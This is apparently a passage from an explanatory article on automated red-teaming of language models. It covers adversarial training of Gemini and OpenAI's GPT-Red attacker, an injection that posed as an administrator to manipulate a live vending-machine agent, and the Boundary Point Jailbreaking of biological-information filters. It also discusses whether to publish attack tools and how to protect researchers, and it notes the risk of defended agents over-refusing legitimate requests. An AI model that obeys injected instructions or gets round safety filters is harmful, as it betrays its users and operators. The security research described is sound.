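Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search, whose strings of random tokens almost stopped working. For the two methods that write ordinary prose, the average fell from 91% to 62%. An attacker needs only one method that works, and with the calendar tool TAP was nearly as successful as before. Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole change. Shi and colleagues think Gemini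 2.5's greater capability may have made it easier to attack with prose, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow injected ones better.

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the new searches for attacks, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was.

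Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public chatbot leaderboard, and the team noticed no loss of general ability. But a chat leaderboard might not show whether an agent had become too cautious about following legitimate instructions.

Training worked best alongside another defence. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. With both the warning and adversarial training, the rate was 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. But the warning could also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against more complex attacks.

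### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger project in *GPT-Red*, a paper named after its attacker model. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, so it is neither an evolutionary algorithm nor a textual-gradient method. But within each attempt it follows a similar loop, testing an attack on the target and revising it based on the reply.

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. OpenAI says this makes it the largest safety training run ever documented.

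1. The program chooses an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender model to do it.
2. It chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a web page or the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender. It receives a record of what the defender did, sometimes with token probabilities and comments from judge models, and revises the attack until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
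4. The program checks that the final attack changes only what a real attacker could change. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models.

GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once. In one exercise it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contained it.

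Training an attacker and its defenders against each other is a form of self-play. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new type of attack and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. AEGIS also alternates between attacker and defender but changes only the prompts.

OpenAI compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a model with fixed weights, the same kind of model but able to test its drafts, and a model that trained through self-play. The defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and became the most robust to direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. This experiment is better evidence for self-play than the before-and-after comparison of two Gemini versions, because it varies only the attacker.

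Self-play against a single defender often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attacks, the same loss of variety that affects evolutionary search. To counter this, OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths. When it trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that succeeded on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each target.

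### GPT-Red against people and live agents

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection contest, which were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model.

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, by contrast, people beat the program, but that contest pooled the successes of all its entrants, whereas the human figure here appears to be an average over the attacks people submitted. OpenAI counts successful scenarios in its announcement, while the paper reports an average attack success rate, so it is unclear how repeated attempts count. The paper also cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss.

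The ability to test drafts explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it had to submit an attack untested, and much better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with queries is the best measure of what the training added.

A second test used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 Mini and ten tasks in which the attacker had to extract private data. The attacker could choose which task to try next and apply lessons from earlier ones. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. Each model had three runs.

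The most realistic trial involved Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which can set prices, order stock and talk to customers on Slack. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent with a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red achieved all three goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said that new safeguards were being tested.

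The trial shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, and few outside attackers would have such a good copy to practise on.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, which it released in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna), on attacks from GPT-Red. It had trained earlier models on attacks from less capable versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that on its hardest test of direct injections, Sol had one sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. The ratio alone doesn't show how often attacks still work, since a drop from 30% to 5% and a drop from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold.

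OpenAI also reports that Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave much higher failure rates.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Attacks people wrote for the 2025 contest | 0% |

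The figure for indirect injections comes from an August update to the system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives slightly lower rates for Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), and notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in use. Indirect injections matter most for agents, so the 0.05% is a poor measure of how safe it is to let GPT-5.6 read email from strangers.

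The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the strongest attacks had worked more than 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 model. OpenAI deliberately made its tests of GPT-5.6 hard. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept out of training one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and everything involving coding agents. The high failure rates on these tests therefore don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, and some apparent failures may be grading errors.

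Training can make models much more resistant to a known class of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a way to plant text that the target treated as its own earlier reasoning. In one test of such attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted about 5% and GPT-5.6 resisted about 96%.

OpenAI checked for excessive refusal by testing general abilities and designing tasks that a model might wrongly refuse. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. The training should also have discouraged needless refusal, since defenders were rewarded for completing the user's task.

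### Adaptive attackers in newer system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further improvement. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in GPT-Red's tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

These are averages per query. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

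OpenAI's jailbreak tests account for persistent attackers. In one test, attackers hold a conversation with Astra and adjust their approach to its answers. Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of the *n* attempts allowed. It did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also covers adaptive attacks, with separate results for different uses and numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance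 of success, eight would be enough to reach 79%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. A single overall rate would have hidden both the model's safety in the coding environment and the danger of exposing an agent to repeated attacks.

Anthropic's next generation of models appears to have been more robust in coding. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's testing programme also includes outside red-teamers and lists a live bug bounty, which pays people for the attacks they find. The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

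### Whether robustness carries over to new attackers

A model trained on one attacker's output might resist new attacks from that attacker but still fail against a different one. Most of the results for GPT-5.6 come from tests with GPT-Red, which also supplied the training data. GPT-Red's indirect attacks in the contest scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time, which is good evidence that the model's resistance extends to unfamiliar tasks, but not that it extends to other attackers.

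The human attacks from the contest provide separate evidence. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one apparent success that OpenAI attributes to a grading error. This is encouraging, but nobody revised the attacks for GPT-5.6. If they are the same attacks behind the human testers' 13%, most had also failed on GPT-5.1.

Astra's results are stronger evidence. The attackers in OpenAI's conversational jailbreak test could adapt to Astra's replies. OpenAI kept them out of training and describes them as "quite different" from the attackers it trained on. In a separate test with fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at a high rate. Both results suggest that training against one set of attackers gives some protection against others, at least for jailbreaks.

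In the Gemini tests, by contrast, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool, so resistance learned on one tool may barely extend to another, even against a search method that helped to produce the training data. Shi and colleagues say that protection against unknown attacks can't be quantified. Their training was much smaller in scope than OpenAI's, so the difference in results may be due to the greater variety of tasks and defenders in GPT-Red's training. More capable models or easier tests could also explain it, and no published experiment separates these explanations.

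GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks than on prompt injections in text. The Next Web reports that human testers still find attacks it misses, and quotes Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, who expects human expertise to remain important. A model can't learn to resist attacks that its attacker never tries, so testers should put some of their effort into these gaps.

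### Outside checks

Only developers can currently carry out adversarial training on this scale and measure its effects on models that millions of people use. But GPT-Red and the data from its training run are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. OpenAI also chose the attacks, tests and judges, so readers can't check whether other choices would have given less favourable results.

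Researchers can test self-play, in which an attacker and a defender are trained together, on models they control. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method for doing this and cites earlier studies in which it worked. Such experiments can support the general approach, but they can't confirm the figures for GPT-5.6.

Testing companies can partly check the finished models. OpenAI had Astra tested with Gray Swan, which runs its own prompt-injection benchmark, and Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Independent researchers can also attack public models, as Franco did with TAP. But these outside testers cannot train the same model with and without the attacks that red-teaming found, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from those attacks.

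## Publishing or withholding automated attack tools

If OpenAI released GPT-Red, outsiders could repeat its tests, but criminals could use it too. Every attack search raises this problem to some degree because the technology is dual-use, meaning that attackers can use it to find the same flaws as testers.

Publishing a search method has longer-lasting effects than publishing a single attack prompt. A developer who learns of a prompt can train the model to refuse it or write a filter that blocks it, but the method can then find others. A new run of Rainbow Teaming found more attacks that worked against the model retrained on its earlier ones. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually report it privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish. That practice suits attack methods less well because there may never be a complete fix.

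### The case for open release

The first argument for openness is that red-teaming should be independent of the companies whose models are tested. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders often can't reproduce companies' reports on their own red-teaming, and that commercial incentives make the reports hard to trust. They quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other civil-society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." Two of the paper's authors, Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, also helped create PAIR.

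According to the paper, some researchers who are unsure how much they may publish share their findings only with close contacts, so other teams can't reproduce the work and the public hears about the most sensitive flaws late. But researchers are also expected to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days. The paper therefore supports eventual publication more than the immediate release of every tool.

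Researchers have already used published methods to correct one another's work. Dang and colleagues could run Rainbow Teaming themselves, and Nguyen and colleagues could compare eight attacks under different judges, only because the original teams had published their methods as well as their success rates.

Openness also helps organisations that can't build their own attack programs. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, gives the example of a team that has just launched an internal chatbot and wants to test, on hardware it already owns, whether anyone can jailbreak it. Aracan recommends garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that runs attacks against any model the user chooses. Microsoft's PyRIT and the testing program Promptfoo are also open source. PyRIT includes a version of TAP, so testers don't have to program the method from the paper.

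Supporters of open release also argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy. If a filter works only while attackers lack a good search program, it will fail as soon as an attacker writes one. Zou and colleagues released GCG's code in 2023, after telling the affected companies about their results, and argued that any dedicated team would have discovered the technique eventually.

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. This is advice about building defences, so a developer can follow it and still refuse to give attackers a finished tool.

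### The case for keeping strong attackers internal

OpenAI deliberately trained malicious skills into its attacker model, GPT-Red. In its announcement, OpenAI says that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries can't access those skills, while users still benefit from the training. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had released it, anyone with a copy could have attacked products that still ran on those models.

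OpenAI has published details of GPT-Red, including how it trained the model, the results and a few sample attacks, but has withheld the model and the training data. Withholding these is an effective barrier because few attackers could afford the computing power to repeat the training. The same policy would achieve much less for REPRO, whose attacker model runs on one consumer graphics card, so anyone able to program the method from a description could also afford to run it.

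OpenAI decides who benefits from GPT-Red because it keeps the attacker internal. OpenAI disclosed the flaws in Andon Labs' vending-machine agent, but other companies that build agents can't run GPT-Red on their own products.

OpenAI uses outside testers as well as internal attackers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that independent experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outsiders can also bring knowledge that a company lacks, for example of law, medicine or regional politics. In one case, red-teamers found a way past DALL-E's safeguards against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened them before deploying the image generator.

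In such exercises, though, the company chooses the testers, the version of the model they see and the risks to focus on. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies' programmes for outside researchers favour people with contacts at the company, and that some applicants never hear back. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they admit this sample is skewed.

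### Partial release: Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took a middle course between publishing and withholding an automated attack tool in February 2026. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated search got past the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI used to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 from giving out dangerous biological information.

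The institute told both companies at least six weeks before publication, and each reproduced the attack with the institute's help. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its filter, and that the result would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's filter without starting from human-written attacks. These confirmations matter because outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, and they are credible because neither company had an interest in exaggerating its own weakness.

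Davies and colleagues explain the main idea of their attack but leave out the code, the attack strings that beat the companies' filters and several technical improvements. To check that these omissions would slow attackers down, they watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that an attacker would need to do substantial further research. They don't report in their impact statement how many engineers took part, how long they worked or whether any succeeded, so it is hard to judge how much protection the omissions provide.

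Withholding code will probably offer less protection as AI agents get better at programming. But the Claudini experiments suggest it still has some value, because the agents did far better when they had the code of existing methods.

Davies and colleagues give several reasons for publishing at all. The attack exploits a general property of filters based on machine learning, so companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI need to know about it. They believe sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring similar ideas. They warn that if researchers have only weak attack programs, defenders may wrongly conclude that their systems are safe.

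Their other reason is that the results point to a practical defence, monitoring batches of queries as well as checking each query separately. A filter that checks one message at a time treats an account's thousandth suspicious message just like its first, whereas a batch monitor can detect that one account, or a group of linked accounts, has set off the filter repeatedly. The institute's search set it off very often, so a batch monitor would have had many flagged queries to work from.

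The flaw's generality can also be an argument for withholding the method, because neither company could simply patch it and both were still working on defences when the paper came out. The claim about sophisticated attackers is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't apply to less skilled ones, who are hindered most by the missing details. The risk is hardest to assess for competent engineers who would not have thought of the method themselves but could work out the missing details after reading about it.

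### Comparing release decisions

The institute had already tested OpenAI's safeguards in private. According to OpenAI, the institute repeatedly attacked prototype safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. Private testing can help developers fix flaws before attackers see the product, but the public learns only what the participants choose to disclose.

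The table compares four decisions about attack tools.

| Tool | Published | Withheld | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | The complete working scanner | Nothing | People can test their own models |
| GCG | Method, code and test requests | Nothing essential | Any dedicated team would have found it |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Main idea, costs and results | Code, successful attack strings and some details | Defenders need to know, but full details would help attackers |
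| GPT-Red | Training method, results and sample attacks | The model and its training data | Adversaries should not get its skills |

Zou and colleagues released their code for GCG, but the institute did not release its code for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, although both teams told the companies first and expected other people to have similar ideas. The institute's decision probably reflected the greater potential for harm. Its attack obtained dangerous biological information from much more capable models and beat filters that had resisted earlier automated attacks.

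Cases like these show what people released and how they justified it, but not what would have happened if they had decided differently. Nobody knows whether criminals would have attacked Anthropic's filter more often if the institute had posted its code, or whether companies would have improved their monitoring without the paper. The comparison also leaves out anyone who found a strong attack and never disclosed it.

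Researchers could answer part of the question by giving groups of engineers different amounts of detail about an attack and measuring how long each group takes to make it work on a private copy of the target. The institute's observation of engineers was a step towards this, but a full experiment would show which details matter most, though not how many real attackers would make the effort.

### How much harm publication adds

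Publishing a tool adds harm only if attackers could not have done the same thing as easily without it. One measure is how much money and time an attack takes. The institute's search cost $330 against Anthropic's filter and $210 against OpenAI's. Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a version of its filter, and people spent about 3,700 hours trying and found only one.

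These figures make such attacks look cheaper than they are. Davies and colleagues spent months developing their method, and they relied on a human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own safety training. They also used accounts exempt from bans.

Bans may be the biggest obstacle for a real attacker. The search sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's. If a filter flagged half of all queries and the company closed an account after 100 flags, an attacker sending 660,000 queries would need 3,300 accounts. Opening new accounts also takes effort. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe an artist who was repeatedly suspended by the image-generation company Midjourney during an investigation of its outputs. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. This might be less of a problem for a criminal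 with stolen cards.

Bans also offer little protection once the search is over. A universal jailbreak works on new requests without further optimisation, so someone who copies or buys the finished prompt can skip the hundreds of thousands of queries that produced it. This is a strong reason to withhold successful attack strings even when publishing the method. An attacker can also avoid bans by running the search against an open model, if the resulting prompts also work on the target model.

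The evidence on how much skill attackers need is mixed. In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that attacking an agent takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. But he also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The most successful contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If expertise is getting scarcer, automated tools become more valuable to attackers, but also to the many companies that can't hire enough testers.

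The harm from publishing an attack tool also depends on what else attackers can use. For ordinary jailbreaks they have many options, since Best-of-N needs very little code and some open models have weak safeguards. In Gray Swan's first competition in 2024, participants often broke Chinese open models within minutes but needed many hours to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who only wants text that all these models can write therefore gains little from a new attack on the best-protected one.

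The institute's attack is more worrying in this respect, because the most capable models may provide biological information that weaker ones can't. Prompt injection also differs because the victim chooses the model, so the attacker can't switch to an easier one.

Records of actual misuse would be better evidence than any of these estimates. In explaining their decisions, neither OpenAI nor Davies and colleagues cite a case of criminals using an attack optimiser. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing*, classes GPT-Red as a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) rather than an incident, because the article it summarises reported no actual harm. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, so the lack of reported harm is unsurprising and is not evidence about the misuse of public tools.

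Companies also publish threat-intelligence reports about the misuse they detect. These reports could document criminals' use of optimisers, but they could easily miss it. If an attacker optimised a prompt on an open model and sent only the finished version to a commercial one, the company might not be able to distinguish it from a prompt written by hand. Both sides of the dispute therefore argue mainly from what attackers could do.

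### Protecting researchers who find flaws

Batch monitoring creates a problem for honest testers, because an automated red-teaming run looks much like an attack. A March 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The terms of service for the main AI products prohibited jailbreaking, and companies could close an account without explanation or even sue. According to the paper, researchers sometimes delayed their work or studied milder problems than they wanted to because they were unsure how companies would react.

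It proposes two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. In the United States, the main legal risks come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and a section of copyright law that bans getting round technical protections. Under the proposal, the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. A company can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so the paper recommends that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, offer their own safe harbours.

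Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder, because it has to distinguish researchers from criminals who send the same kinds of query. The paper suggests that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and give them access through keys that identify the organisation. Another option is an independently reviewed appeals process for suspended accounts. The keys would suit automated searches particularly well, since a company could exempt them from bans and keep its batch monitoring for everyone else.

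Criminals might pretend to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that this protection depends on how people behave, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it when a court examined the case. This answer works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a company that waits to see what an attacker does with a jailbreak may act too late.

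Safe-harbour policies can change quickly. OpenAI extended its own to cover academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper. The paper's survey of company policies is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to current terms.

Researchers may also struggle to find the right place to report an attack. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. The rules could be confusing even within one company. Google's reward programme covered three of the four types of prompt attack it defined, and reports about harmful content had to go elsewhere.

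These gaps matter most for attacks that transfer between models, because a single search may expose flaws in several companies' models. Organisations that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so the researcher has to contact each company separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts and then built an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. It turns one set of answers into a standard report and can send it to several organisations.

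*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a flaw-reporting system in July. The system was then still at the demonstration stage, and its reports reached only a few organisations. Wider sharing should speed up repairs. But each additional recipient of a universal jailbreak increases the chance of a leak, so the report might need to describe the flaw without giving the working prompt.

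### Bounties, contests and common procedures

Bounties and contests pay people to report attacks instead of selling or using them. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its public platform, Arena, with a contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Contestants attack agents in simulated environments, which Gray Swan first tests for ways an agent could escape. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

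Gray Swan restricts access according to the danger. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public platform has its safeguards in place. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and admits only vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. This lets skilled attackers work on dangerous systems without publishing what they find. But Gray Swan earns money from the developers whose models it tests, so its contests don't fully meet the demand for independence.

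Common procedures can improve testing without spreading new attack methods. *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security non-profit OWASP, divides a test into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and emphasises ethical testing and reproducible findings. To make an attack search reproducible, a tester would need to record at least the target's version, the judge, the qualification threshold and the number of attempts. Testers can safely publish most of this information even when they have to withhold the successful prompts.

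### Legal duties to test in the European Union

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying code of practice as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The experts who led its drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15.

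The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to building safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and to testing those safeguards with techniques that are at least state of the art. When signatories measure what a model can do, they must draw out its abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. The chapter lists red-teaming as one possible method and does not prescribe a search algorithm. But if someone publishes a stronger attack tool, potential misusers can obtain it, and developers may have to improve their own tests.

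Signatories also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not use legal or technical means to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results. This protection is close to the two safe harbours that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed, but it applies to evaluators whom the company has selected under its published criteria. It may not cover a researcher who tests the model without being selected.

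The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is six weeks, which matches the minimum notice the AI Security Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI and is less than half the 90 days security researchers usually allow. A company may insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk. A universal jailbreak for dangerous biological information could well meet that test, so the limit may not apply to the attacks whose publication is most disputed.
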